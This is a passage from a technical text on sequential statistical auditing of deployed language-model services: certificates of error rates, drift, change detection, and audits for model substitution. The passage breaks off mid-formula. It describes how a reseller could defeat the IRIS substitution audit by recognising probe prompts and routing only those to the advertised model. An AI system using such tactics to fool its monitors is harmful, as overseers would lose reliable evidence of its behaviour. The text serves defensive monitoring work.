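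Each threshold has its own wealth, which changes according to the bet described above only when an answer is within that threshold. Khosravi and Huo divide the allowed failure probability equally among the thresholds. Their main experiments use 15 thresholds and a total failure probability of 10%, so a certificate requires a wealth of 150. The basic method verifies every answer, including those the service withholds, because the withheld answers are needed to determine whether a higher threshold would be safe.

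The resulting guarantee is that, with high probability, the actual share of errors among released answers stays below the limit plus a margin at every moment. The margin shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of answers released. It is necessary because, even with a safe threshold, the first few answers can by chance contain too many errors.

The proof assumes that the operator fixes the model and its scores before each verdict and updates them only between rounds. It also assumes that the error rate does not fall as the threshold rises, and that a threshold remains safe once it has become safe. Retraining can break this last condition. A variant cancels all certificates at set times and allows for a declared amount of drift. Only what the verifier flags counts as an error, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the verifier cannot detect.

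For a single threshold that covers all answers, the method's upper bound on the expected number of checks is

$$\frac{4\,(\log(1/\alpha)+1)}{(\varepsilon-p)^2}.$$

Khosravi and Huo call the method rate-optimal because this upper bound and their lower bound depend on the gap $\varepsilon-p$ and on $\alpha$ in the same way. The two bounds differ greatly when the limit is low. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $p = 0.5\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the upper bound is about 640,000 checks and the lower bound is about 1,700.

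Part of this difference comes from slack in the proof, but the method's default stake is also far too small for rare errors. It divides the estimated gap by $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, the largest possible squared result, whereas the best stake divides by the variance, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. In the example, the default stake is about 0.005 in size instead of 0.5, and certification would take about 118,000 checks, about 60 times the optimum. Replacing the default with one of the earlier stake rules would fix this without affecting validity. The default is less harmful at the limits in the paper's main experiments, 5% to 40%.

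In those experiments, the model answered 31.5% of medical exam questions wrong. With the error limit set at 20%, the method released 39% of the answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. Across eight benchmarks and six limits, none of the 480 simulated streams counted as a violation. But each stream replayed the same test questions 30 times in shuffled order, so the streams contain less independent evidence than their length suggests. There were also no violations in 16 tests with deliberately unfavorable orderings, but the method released no answers in nine of them.

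The number of violations also depends on how a violation is defined. In one test, a separate training process kept updating a mathematics model while the method chose which answers to release under an error limit of 40%. In one run, the error rate among released answers reached 57.7% after an initial period that the test ignored. This did not count as a violation because it was within the margin, but a customer whose contract sets a 40% limit might consider it one.

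A version for expensive verifiers checks each answer with a known probability and applies Horvitz–Thompson weights to the results. Khosravi and Huo tested it on mathematics problems in 20 runs of 2,000 rounds each, with the error rate limit set at 40%.

| Share of rounds checked | First certificate (round) | Delay | Checks by then | Answers released | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
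| 100% | 70 | 1.0 | 70 | 93% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 2.0 | 69 | 86% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 4.5 | 62 | 71% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 10.1 | 71 | 47% | 6 of 20 |

Checking less often hardly changes the number of checks needed before the first certificate, so it mainly lengthens the wait for the same evidence. Violations also increase, but most must have been temporary, because the final share of errors averaged between 18% and 31%, well below the limit. They would still matter under a contract that applies at every moment.

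### Auditing for a substituted model

A customer who suspects that a reseller sometimes answers with a cheaper model can also use the alarm test. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present an audit called IRIS that needs only the text of the answers. It prompts the service for random digits or bits, because each model's answers to such prompts are biased in a characteristic way. A classifier trained on known models then flags an answer as a "tell" if it looks unusual for the advertised model. The advertised model also produces some tells, so the audit compares the service's rate of tells with the rate measured on a trusted copy.

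IRIS fixes the number of queries in advance. In its main test, Zhang and colleagues mixed real answers from 17 models so that 30% came from a substitute, and made 80 queries per audit. For the 218 of 272 model pairs that differed enough to pass a preliminary check, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, it detected the substitution 30% of the time. The false-alarm rate for honest services averaged 1.7%, but it was 56% for one pair.

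A sequential audit would continue until the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an honest service produces tells on 5% of queries and the substitute on 75%. A service that diverts 30% of its requests to the substitute then produces tells on 26%. If the auditor allows a 1% chance of a false alarm, her wealth threshold is 100. With the best stake for 26%, the formula above gives about 19 queries before the alarm. In practice it takes a few more, because each tell multiplies her wealth by 5.2 and the last one can carry it well past 100.

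This betting test never clears an honest service. Wald's sequential test (1945) uses the same likelihood ratio but adds a lower boundary. If the auditor accepts a 10% chance of missing the substitution, she can stop and clear the service when the ratio falls to 0.1. In this example, Wald's test takes about 15 queries on average for an honest service and slightly more for one that diverts requests. A fixed-size test with the same two error rates needs about 35. However, the lower boundary is set for one planned diversion rate, so a service that diverts only 5% of its requests will usually pass.

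Zhang and colleagues prefer a fixed number of queries because a client can then price and contest the audit before it begins, but the number is hard to choose well. When IRIS planned audits for 90% detection at a 30% diversion rate, it chose 112 queries on average, and detection averaged 73%. It reached the 90% target for fewer than one in five model pairs because it had estimated the tell rates from only about 33 answers per pair. A sequential auditor does not need to know in advance how different the two models are. An auditor can also combine the two approaches by using the planned number as an upper limit on a sequential audit.

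Neither approach works if the auditor has the honest tell rate wrong. The worst false-alarm rates in IRIS came from 22 pairs for which the trusted sample contained no tells, so the assumed rate was zero. Such mistakes are more serious in sequential testing, because a bettor who learns her stake from the data will eventually accuse an honest service if the true honest rate is even slightly above the assumed one. The remedy is to bet against an upper confidence limit for the honest rate. In IRIS, a similar correction reduced the average false-alarm rate to 0.65% and detection from 85% to 78%, although one pair still had a false-alarm rate of 39%.

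A reseller could also evade the audit by recognizing requests for random digits and sending only those to the advertised model. Rewording the requests makes this harder, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable filter would still defeat the audit.

### Guarantees for a fixed horizon

An auditor who plans to look only once can fix the number of checks in advance. She needs about 2,600 checks for a 90% chance of certifying that a service with a 0.5% error rate is below the 1% limit. The sequential test with the best stake certifies the same service within 2,600 checks in about 79% of audits, but it needs fewer checks on average, 1,900. The auditor can also continue a sequential audit that is still undecided, whereas she cannot simply add checks to a failed single-look test and repeat it.

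Hajihashemi and Shen give a different kind of fixed-horizon guarantee by controlling the error rate instead of testing it. They set targets for two rates over a stream of $T$ rounds, the share of wrong responses that their system accepts and the share of correct ones that it rejects. The system routes each response to one of several lightweight verifiers and adjusts that verifier's acceptance threshold whenever it queries the oracle and finds that the response is wrong. If the target for accepting wrong responses is 5%, the threshold rises by 0.95 of a step when the system had accepted the response and falls by 0.05 of a step when it had not. These moves balance when the system accepts one in 20 wrong responses. The system also divides each move by the known probability of querying the oracle.

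Unlike the certificates above, this doesn't assume that the difficulty of requests stays the same. But the guarantee applies to totals over the stream. The system can accept too many errors early and make up for them later, so meeting its target doesn't show that the rate was acceptable on a particular day. The guarantee also limits the share of wrong responses that the system accepts, rather than accepted errors as a share of all traffic. If 1% of responses are wrong and the system accepts 5% of those, accepted errors make up 0.05% of traffic. If 20% are wrong, they make up 1%, but the system meets its target in both cases.

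### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate bounds the overall error rate. It doesn't show whether a particular response is correct, and it doesn't bound the error rate for a particular kind of request unless that kind was tested separately. A topic that makes up 1% of the traffic could produce wrong answers half the time and add only half a percentage point to the overall rate.

The 5% is the chance that an audit of an unacceptable service ends in a certificate. The share of certificates that are false can be much higher. Suppose 90 of 100 audited services are exactly at the limit and the other 10 are good enough to pass. The auditor will issue about 4.5 false certificates and 10 correct ones, so nearly a third of the certificates will be false. A service may lack a certificate only because its error rate is close to the limit or its audit has been short.

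The certificate covers later traffic only on the assumption that the error rate stays the same, so it expires when the model or the type of traffic changes. Because the rate can also rise without an announced change, the auditor should keep checking after she issues the certificate. A steep fall in her wealth during these later checks is a sign that the rate has risen.

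## What the bounds cover when the error rate drifts

On 5 August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic over the servers, raised that share. It peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached the last platform two weeks later. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the misrouted requests received a wrong answer.

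Users complained from early August, but Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Two other bugs overlapped with this one and produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

If an auditor had counted every misrouted request as an error and traffic had been steady, the hour at 16% would have raised the average error rate since 5 August by only about 0.02 percentage points. She could have had a valid bound on that average and still have learned almost nothing from it about the worst hour. Other bounds from the earlier sections don't cover even the average once the rate changes.

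### The running average and its lag

In the Hoeffding process, each check $i$ has its own error rate $p_i$, and the proof does not require these rates to be equal. The bound therefore covers the running average error rate under any drift. The same holds for the stitched and mixture versions, because each process in them uses one fixed $\lambda$ for the whole stream.

The empirical-Bernstein bound of Howard and colleagues has the same target. They point out that the observations don't need to be independent or have the same mean. The error rate can depend on earlier results, as it did at Anthropic, where a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

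*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives a confidence sequence based on the normal approximation that also covers the running average when means and variances change. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of long streams. When errors are rare, an auditor should probably wait to rely on it until she has seen a fair number of errors, not just run many checks.

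The running average responds slowly to a change. Suppose a service has an error rate of 0.5% for 90 days and then jumps to 5%, with the same traffic every day. After $d$ more days the average, in percent, is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.5 + 5d}{90+d}.$$

It passes 1% only after 11.25 days. In general, if the rate was $a$ for $n$ days and then rises to $b$, the average needs

$$n\,\frac{\varepsilon-a}{b-\varepsilon}$$

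days to reach a limit $\varepsilon$ between them. The delay is proportional to the length of the good record, so after a full year at 0.5% it would be about 46 days.

The average is also slow to recover. If the operator repairs the service after 20 days at 5%, the average is 1.3%, and it takes another 70 days at 0.5% to fall back below 1%. During those 70 days, the auditor would report a breach even though the service is working normally.

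Running more checks a day barely speeds up detection of the jump. With 5,000 checks a day, the lower limit from the stitched empirical-Bernstein bound passes 1% about 12.8 days after the jump. Only a day and a half of that delay comes from statistical uncertainty. The rest occurs because the average lags behind the current error rate. An alarm test started on the day of the jump, with a stake suited to a rate of 5%, would need about 73 checks, or some 20 minutes of traffic, to detect it.

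### When early checks count for more

Some confidence sequences use a $\lambda$ that shrinks as the audit goes on, so that the auditor doesn't have to choose a sample size to aim at. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give such versions of both the Hoeffding and the empirical-Bernstein bound. They are easy to compute because they have a closed form, with the interval centered on the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda_iE_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda_i}.$$

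If the rate is constant, any weighted average of the results estimates it. If the rate drifts, the interval covers the weighted average of the rates,

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda_ip_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda_i},$$

and because $\lambda_i$ shrinks, early checks count for more than late ones. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states this explicitly for a related closed-form sequence, designed for data without an upper bound. Its two other constructions yield only a joint region for the whole list of means, and the paper leaves the shape of that region to future work.

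In a stream of 10,000 checks whose error rate is 0% for the first half and 2% for the second, the running average ends at 1.0%. If $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{i}$, the second half gets $1-\sqrt{1/2}$, or 29%, of the total weight, and the weighted average is about 0.6%. Under the default formula for the Hoeffding version, $\lambda_i$ shrinks slightly faster, which lowers the weighted average to about 0.5%.

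In the empirical-Bernstein version, $\lambda_i$ also falls when the estimated variance rises. In this stream, $\lambda_i$ stays at its cap of 1/2 during the error-free half and drops to about 0.09 by the last check. The second half then has a quarter of the weight, so the target is again about 0.5%. Because the weights depend on the results, the target is partly random.

The direction of the bias depends on the direction of the drift. If the bad half comes first, weights of $1/\sqrt{i}$ give an average of 1.4%, and an upper limit is merely too cautious. The dangerous case is a service that gets worse, because it looks better than it is. In the example with 90 good days, an average with these weights would take about 24 days to pass 1%, twice as long as the plain average.

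Stitching and mixtures also use many values of $\lambda$, but they don't have this problem because they run a separate process for each value from the first check onward and compare the results. The closed-form versions change the value within one process.

### What a betting bound rejects

In a betting bound, each result $X_i$ multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)$. If the error rate at that check is $p_i$, the expected multiplier is $1+\lambda_i(p_i-m)$. An upper limit uses negative stakes $\lambda_i$, so the expected multiplier is at most 1 whenever $p_i \geq m$. An auditor who rejects $m$ can therefore conclude that the error rate was below $m$ at some point, but not that the average rate was below $m$.

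Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that under drift the wealth depends on the entire sequence of rates, not just their average. In their simulation, the mean changed abruptly after 1,000 observations. The betting sequence then failed to cover the running average, while their empirical-Bernstein sequence still covered it.

The stream with no errors in the first half and 2% in the second shows how this happens. Suppose the auditor uses the default plug-in stakes with a cap of 1/2 and bets against a rate of 1%, which is the true average. During the error-free half, she bets the cap and multiplies her wealth by about $e^{25}$. In the second half, her stake shrinks as errors appear, so 100 errors divide her wealth by only about $e^{19}$, while correct responses multiply it by about $e^{8}$. She ends with roughly a million times her starting money and rejects the true average. Her 95% upper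 limit is about 0.7%.

A bettor who had kept the stake at the cap would have lost half her remaining money at each of the 100 errors. She would have ended with far less than she started with and would not have rejected an error rate of 1%.

The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means shows why a constant stake is safe. Let $\bar p_t$ be the running average rate and fix a negative stake $\lambda$ above $-1/(1-m)$. Consider

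$$N_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1+\lambda(X_i-m)}{1+\lambda(p_i-m)}.$$

Every factor has expected value 1 given the past, so $N_t$ is a martingale whatever the rates do. The auditor can't compute it, because she doesn't know the rates, but she needs it only for the proof. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda(p_i-m)\bigr) \leq \bigl(1+\lambda(\bar p_t-m)\bigr)^t.$$

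If $\bar p_t \geq m$, the right side is at most 1, so the denominator of $N_t$ is at most 1 and the auditor's actual wealth is at most $N_t$. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her wealth is ever at least $1/\alpha$ while $\bar p_t \geq m$ is at most $\alpha$.

The argument fails when the stake changes. Suppose one check has $p_i = 0$ and a stake of $-0.5$, and another has $p_i = 2\%$ and a stake of $-0.09$. The average rate is 1%, but the expected multipliers against $m = 1\%$ are 1.005 and 0.9991, and their product is greater than 1. A bettor who stakes a lot while the error rate is low and little while it is high can expect to win against the true average.

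For a certificate at a single limit, then, a constant stake or a mixture of constant stakes chosen in advance also works for the running average. The certificate holds at any moment when the wealth is at or above $1/\alpha$. A full confidence sequence needs one more step, because the running average moves and the candidate that has to survive moves with it. The auditor can deal with this by writing the multiplier as

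$$\frac{1+\kappa X_i}{1+\kappa m}$$

and using the same constant $\kappa$, between $-1$ and 0, for every candidate $m$. For each $m$ this is an ordinary bet with a constant stake. At $m = \bar p_t$, the same inequality gives

$$K_t(\bar p_t) = \frac{\prod(1+\kappa X_i)}{(1+\kappa\bar p_t)^t} \leq \prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1+\kappa X_i}{1+\kappa p_i}.$$

The right side is a martingale that doesn't depend on $m$, so the resulting upper limit covers the running average at every check. With $\kappa = -0.23$, a value suited to about 100 errors, the limit in the example is 1.3%, regardless of the order in which the errors occur.

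This bet is also closely related to the empirical-Bernstein bound with a guess of 0. That bound replaces $1/(1+\kappa m)$ with the slightly smaller $e^{-\kappa m}$, which makes it only slightly looser when $m$ is small.

Drift weakens alarms less than it weakens certificates. Under any betting system, an alarm refutes the claim that the error rate never exceeded the limit. It is useful to learn that the rate was too high at some point, but knowing only that it was acceptable at some point is a poor basis for a certificate.

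An alarm account also has a lag, because it loses money while the service is good. With a limit of 1% and a constant stake suited to an error rate of 2%, the bettor has about $e^{-2986}$ of her money left after 90 days at 0.5% and 5,000 checks a day. If the rate then jumps to 5%, she needs about 24 days to win it back and reach 20. Letting the account start afresh remedies this but causes more false alarms.

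### Keeping the tightest limit so far

If the error rate is constant, the auditor may keep the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit she has seen. This running intersection, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas include in their results for a constant mean, keeps the coverage guarantee and can make the interval noticeably narrower.

When the error rate drifts, intersecting the current interval with earlier ones is invalid, even if the bound covers the running average at every check. An interval from last month covers the running average as of last month, which may differ from today's.

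Suppose a service has an error rate of 0.5% and the auditor finds 33 errors in 6,600 checks. Using the stitched empirical-Bernstein bound with half of $\alpha$ on each side, she gets an upper limit of 1.0%. The error rate then jumps to 10%. After 6,600 more checks, the running average is 5.25% and her newly computed upper limit is above 6%. The lowest upper limit so far is still 1.0%, and it will stay there however high the error rate goes.

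About 990 checks after the jump, the lower limit passes 1.0%. The intersection of the intervals is then empty, because no value lies both above the highest lower limit and below the lowest upper limit. If the rate were constant, this would happen with probability at most 5% over the whole audit, so an empty intersection is evidence that some assumption has failed. Howard and colleagues think drift is the likely explanation, though a change in the verifier's false-alarm rate could have the same effect.

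The reported interval is most misleading at the checks just before it collapses. It looks most precise then, because it has shrunk to a narrow range around 1.0%, but the running average is about 1.7% and the current rate is 10%.

Howard and colleagues describe an approach, which they attribute to Johari and co-workers, of discarding the old data and starting again when the interval becomes empty. They object that the experimenter goes from a very precise estimate to almost none within a single observation, and may already have acted on the bad estimate. When the target moves, they recommend using the plain intervals without intersection.

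An auditor who reports only an upper limit gets no warning that the error rate has risen, because the range from zero to the lowest upper limit so far cannot become empty. Even with two limits, a rise from 0.5% to 0.9% would not empty the interval in this example.

A certificate can hide the same mistake, because the auditor doesn't withdraw it when her wealth later falls. If the rate may drift, she should date the certificate and say which responses it covers.

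### Weighted checks and the realised error rate

The realised error rate is the most robust target, because the auditor can bound it without using the error probabilities. Howard and colleagues take this approach to randomized trials. They treat each patient's outcomes with and without treatment as fixed numbers, so the only randomness comes from the coin flip that assigns the treatment. The coin's bias may depend on earlier results. Their target is the average treatment effect among the patients so far, which changes with every new patient. An empirical-Bernstein bound on inverse-probability-weighted outcomes covers this average at every moment.

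In an audit, the error indicators take the place of the patients' outcomes. The Horvitz–Thompson value $Z_t$ has mean $E_t$ over the coin toss. A bound that allows a different mean in every round therefore covers the realised error rate under any drift, as long as the server commits to each response before the toss.

These bounds are moderately wider than ordinary intervals. In one simulated trial, the bound of Howard and colleagues was about twice as wide as the ordinary interval at sample sizes from 100 to 100,000 patients.

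Weighting matters more under drift because auditors tend to check more when they see more errors. Suppose the error rate is 0.5% for 90 days and 5% for the next 10, and the auditor responds by raising her verification probability from 5% to 50%. More than half of her checks now come from the last ten days, and the raw share of errors among the checks is about 2.9%. The true share among all responses is 0.95%, which the Horvitz–Thompson average estimates correctly. The same bias arises on a smaller scale if she checks a fixed number of responses each day while traffic varies, since each response on a quiet day then has a higher chance of selection.

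Weights correct for which responses the auditor checked, but they don't fix a bound that covers the wrong quantity. If she applies a shrinking $\lambda$ to the values $Z_t$, the bound covers a weighted share of errors in which early responses count more. If she applies adaptive stakes to them, she is again testing a constant mean. In the simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the betting sequence failed even though its outcomes were correctly weighted.

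Weights also cannot turn a bound on the error rate over the whole record into a bound on the current error rate. Suppose a service answers 200,000 requests, 2,000 of them wrongly, and the auditor verifies 5% at random and finds 100 errors. The stitched empirical-Bernstein bound gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the realised error rate, which is 1.0%. The limit is the same whether the errors are spread evenly over the record or make up the last 2,000 responses. In the second case the service has stopped working, but the limit is still correct. To detect this failure, the auditor has to estimate the error rate over recent responses only.

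The table lists what each method covers when the rate drifts. The last column gives the 95% upper limit for the stream used above, which has 5,000 checks with no errors followed by 5,000 with 100 errors. The running average rate is 1.0%, so any limit below that fails to cover it. The last row assumes that these 10,000 checks are a uniform 5% sample of 200,000 responses.

| Method | What the upper limit covers under drift | Limit in the example |
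|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, stitched | running average rate | 3.0% |
| Empirical-Bernstein, stitched | running average rate | 1.5% |
| Betting with the same constant $\kappa$ for every candidate | running average rate | 1.3% |
| Empirical-Bernstein with shrinking $\lambda$ | weighted average that favors early checks, here about 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Betting with adaptive stakes | no average; the rate was below the limit at some point | 0.7% |
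| Lowest empirical-Bernstein limit so far | nothing current; an average at some earlier time | 0.2% |
| Empirical-Bernstein on Horvitz–Thompson values, stitched | realised error rate of all responses served | 1.5% |

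## Following an error rate that changes

Past checks cannot bound the error rate of the next response without a further assumption. Two services might behave identically up to response $t$, after which service A continues with an error rate of 1% and service B gets every response wrong. An auditor computes an upper limit for response $t+1$ from her data up to response $t$. For service B, a valid 95% limit must equal 100% in at least 95% of audits. Her data have the same distribution for both services, so the limit must also equal 100% in at least 95% of audits of service A.

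Waiting for response $t+1$ hardly helps the auditor. If she verifies 5% of responses, the two records can differ only in the 5% of cases where she verifies that response, so a valid limit still equals 100% in at least 90% of audits. This holds for any number of earlier checks and any method of computing the limit.

The auditor can get a useful limit by assuming that the error rate moves slowly or changes only at known times. If she can assume neither, she can still try to detect a change soon after it happens.

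### Sliding windows

Suppose the error rate can change by at most $\nu$ from one request to the next. The auditor averages $Z_t$ over the last $w$ requests only. The oldest of these is $w$ requests old, so the next response's rate exceeds the average rate in the window by at most $\nu w$. This is the staleness. With $L = \log(1/\alpha)$ and a variance of about $p/\pi$ per request, the noise is about $\sqrt{2pL/(\pi w)}$. A longer window has less noise but more staleness, and the sum

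$$\nu w+\sqrt{\frac{2pL}{\pi w}}$$

is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$\nu = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{2pL}{\pi w^3}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \left(\frac{pL}{2\pi\nu^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Take $p = 1\%$, $\pi = 5\%$, $L = 3$ and a rate that can move by one percentage point per 100,000 requests.

| Window (requests) | Staleness (points) | Noise (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
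| 31,000 (best) | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.35 |

The total at the best length is proportional to $(\nu pL/\pi)^{1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many checks. The staleness allowance is larger than necessary, because the average request in the window is only half as old as the oldest. Using $\nu w/2$ instead lengthens the best window to about 49,000 requests and lowers the total to 0.74 points. The noise formula underestimates the noise when errors are rare. A window of 31,000 requests contains only about 15 detected errors, and a Chernoff bound, which doesn't need a normal approximation, gives a noise of 0.76 points.

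These figures are for a single look. Windows that share no data fail almost independently, so if each has the same chance of failing, one will eventually fail. The auditor therefore has to divide $\alpha$ among her updates. At 100,000 requests a day and one update every 3,100 requests, she makes about 11,800 updates a year. An equal split raises $L$ from 3 to 12.4. The best window grows to about 50,000 requests, and the total rises to 1.5 points, or about 1.8 with the Chernoff bound. Between updates she adds $\nu$ for every new request, at most 0.03 points in all.

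The weak point is that no amount of checking can confirm $\nu$. The load-balancing change at Anthropic raised the share of misrouted requests abruptly, and a small $\nu$ would not have allowed for that. Even after such a jump, the window limit without the staleness term covers the average rate in the window, and it reacts much faster than a limit on the whole record. When the rate jumps from 0.5% to 5%, the average over 31,000 requests passes 1% after about 3,450 requests, or 50 minutes, whereas the running average over a 90-day record takes more than 11 days.

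Lamaakal and colleagues' controller answers normally and makes corrections that need few resources while its windowed limit is below the target. When the limit rises above the target, it withholds answers or passes inputs to a person, and schedules a rollback or retraining. They tested this on tissue images from a series of hospitals, with a target of 20%. A monitor that only raised alarms had 46 safety violations, the controller without the limit had 7, and the full controller had none. Adding the limit raised operating costs from 18.7 to 24.6 units but cut the recovery time from 98 steps to 62. But at step 1,000, their union bound needs about 370 labels, none showing an error, to certify the 20% target, unless the labels cover much of the window. The full controller may therefore have avoided violations partly by passing many inputs to people, and the main results don't report how many.

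### Restarting at each release

If the error rate changes only when the operator changes something, the auditor can start a new confidence sequence at every release. She divides $\alpha$ among the sequences as she would among certificates for successive model versions. She can also restart whenever the data look suspicious, as long as the new sequence uses only later checks and gets the next share of $\alpha$.

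If a service releases a new version every week for a year and divides $\alpha$ equally among the releases, each sequence gets $\alpha/52$. A release without errors then needs about 690 checks, instead of 300, to certify a limit of 1%. At a true rate of 0.5%, even the best stake needs about 4,500 checks on average, which takes most of a day at 5,000 checks a day. The service therefore runs without a certificate for about one day a week.

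The auditor can still use the previous version's error rate to choose her first stakes or the prior of her mixture.

Every change that could affect answers has to count as a release, such as a new system prompt, a different number format or a new routing rule. An auditor who had restarted only for new models would have missed the load-balancing change at Anthropic. Restarts also don't help when users start asking harder questions, because nobody records when that happens. The variant of Conformal Selective Acting that cancels certificates at set times adds a declared allowance for such drift.

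### Detecting a change

In the earlier example, an alarm account that started on the first day needed 24 days to win back its losses and detect the jump. The remedy is to open a new account at every check. Let $\Lambda_n^{(j)}$ be the wealth after check $n$ of a bettor who starts with 1 just before check $j$ and bets that the error rate is above $m$. *E-detectors* (2022) combines these accounts in two ways:

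$$M_n^{\text{CU}} = \max_{j\leq n}\Lambda_n^{(j)}, \qquad M_n^{\text{SR}} = \sum_{j\leq n}\Lambda_n^{(j)}.$$

The labels stand for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, two classical detection methods. With a constant stake, the auditor needs to store only one number for each:

$$M_n^{\text{CU}} = \max(M_{n-1}^{\text{CU}},1)\,(1+\lambda(X_n-m)),$$

$$M_n^{\text{SR}} = (M_{n-1}^{\text{SR}}+1)\,(1+\lambda(X_n-m)).$$

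As long as the rate stays at or below $m$, each account is worth at most 1 on average. After $n$ checks there are $n$ accounts, so their sum is worth at most $n$ on average. The same holds at a stopping time $\tau$, where $E[M_\tau] \leq E[\tau]$, and a process with this property is called an e-detector. If the auditor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches a threshold $A$, then

$$A \leq E[M_\tau] \leq E[\tau].$$

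The average number of checks until a false alarm, known as the average run length, is therefore at least $A$. The maximum is never larger than the sum, so it has the same guarantee.

Suppose the auditor makes 5,000 checks a day and accepts one false alarm per 100 days on average, so she sets $A = 500{,}000$. With a limit of 1% and a stake suited to an error rate of 5%, the CUSUM version detects a jump to 5% after about 320 checks, or an hour and a half, no matter how long the rate had stayed within the limit. If the rate rises only to 2%, detection with a stake suited to 2% takes about 3,400 checks, or 16 hours. She can cover many possible rates by averaging e-detectors with different stakes, as the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains. An equal mixture of ten stakes adds at most about 56 checks to the 320-check delay.

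This guarantee is weaker than the one for a certificate. With an average run length of 100 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten days is roughly 10% if the error rate is exactly at the limit. But a detector that always reacts to a change within a fixed number of checks cannot do much better, because chance will eventually produce a sequence of errors that looks like a change and triggers a false alarm.

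To limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the auditor can give the account that opens at check $j$ a starting capital of $6/(\pi^2j^2)$ instead of 1 (with $\pi$ the circle constant). All accounts together then start with at most 1, and Ville's inequality applies to their sum. The price, as *E-detectors* points out, is a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time of the change and therefore has no upper bound. The growth is slow, though:

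| Method, for a jump from 0.5% to 5% after 90 days | False-alarm guarantee | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| One account from the first day, stake for 2% | 5% chance, ever | 24 days |
| Lower limit on the running average | 5% chance, ever | 12.8 days |
| Accounts with shrinking capital, stake for 5% | 5% chance, ever | 3.4 hours |
| CUSUM e-detector, stake for 5% | one per 100 days on average | 1.5 hours |

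An auditor who can wait two more hours may prefer the probability guarantee.

These alarms require a limit $m$ chosen in advance. For detecting a change from any rate to any other, Ramdas and colleagues refer to the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023). After each check, the auditor builds a second confidence sequence that starts at the newest result and works back in time. If nothing has changed, the forward and backward intervals should all contain the same rate. She declares a change when a forward interval and a backward one do not overlap.

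Here too, the guarantee limits how often false alarms occur. The forward sequence fails with probability at most $\alpha$, but she builds a new backward sequence at every check, and each of those can also fail with probability up to $\alpha$. The chance of a false alarm by check $n$ is therefore at most $(n+1)\alpha$, which implies an average run length of at least about $1/(2\alpha)$. To guarantee an average of about 500,000 checks before a false alarm, she has to set $\alpha$ to one in a million. She also has to go back through the record after every check.

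*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses bets to address the same problem. It separately tests each distribution that all the data might share if nothing has changed. It then takes the smallest resulting value, so an alarm requires strong evidence against every such distribution. One version controls the average run length, and another controls the probability of a false alarm.

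### Testing for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas test only whether a deployed model has become worse by more than a chosen tolerance, because many changes in traffic do no harm. Before deployment, the auditor computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate from a labelled sample of fixed size. After deployment, she updates a lower confidence limit on the running average error rate. She raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance. If each limit is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

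For example, 100 errors in 10,000 checks before deployment give a single-look upper limit of about 1.2%. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, the alarm line is at 1.7%. A sample of 1,000 checks, the size used in most of the paper's experiments, would be too small for a service with rare errors. In the paper's main simulation, a sample of that size added about 2.5 percentage points to the estimate.

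In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones. They set the alarm's tolerance at 10 points. Only shifting the digits consistently triggered it, although to a person that distortion looks the least harmful of those they tried. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photo, and only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the right label too often. An auditor who watched only the inputs could easily have misjudged both cases.

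They also simulated gradual drift by changing the mix of classes after every 200 observations. The empirical-Bernstein mixture was the only bound in their comparison that stayed valid, and it consistently detected the harmful rise in the running average. Because that average lags behind the current rate, the paper mentions starting a new test at every step and stopping at the first rejection. A 1971 result of Lorden's implies that the average run length is then at least $1/\delta$ if each test has a false-alarm probability of $\delta$.

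### Routing between a fast and a slow model

In the methods above, the auditor watches the error rate. An operator can also control it by changing how many answers come from the cheaper of two models. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced B-PAC, which does this with a "thinking" model that reasons at length and a non-thinking one that answers directly.

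The non-thinking model answers every request first, and the system computes an uncertainty score $s_t$ from the answer's token probabilities. If the score is at or above a threshold, the thinking model answers instead. If it is below, the thinking model still answers with a small probability $\rho_t$. Each call to the thinking model also checks the first answer by showing whether the two models agree. The verification probability $\pi_t$ is therefore 1 at or above the threshold and $\rho_t$ below it.

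For each candidate threshold $u$, the system computes

$$Z_t(u) = (1-\rho_{\min})\,\frac{A_tE_t}{\pi_t}\quad\text{if } s_t<u,$$

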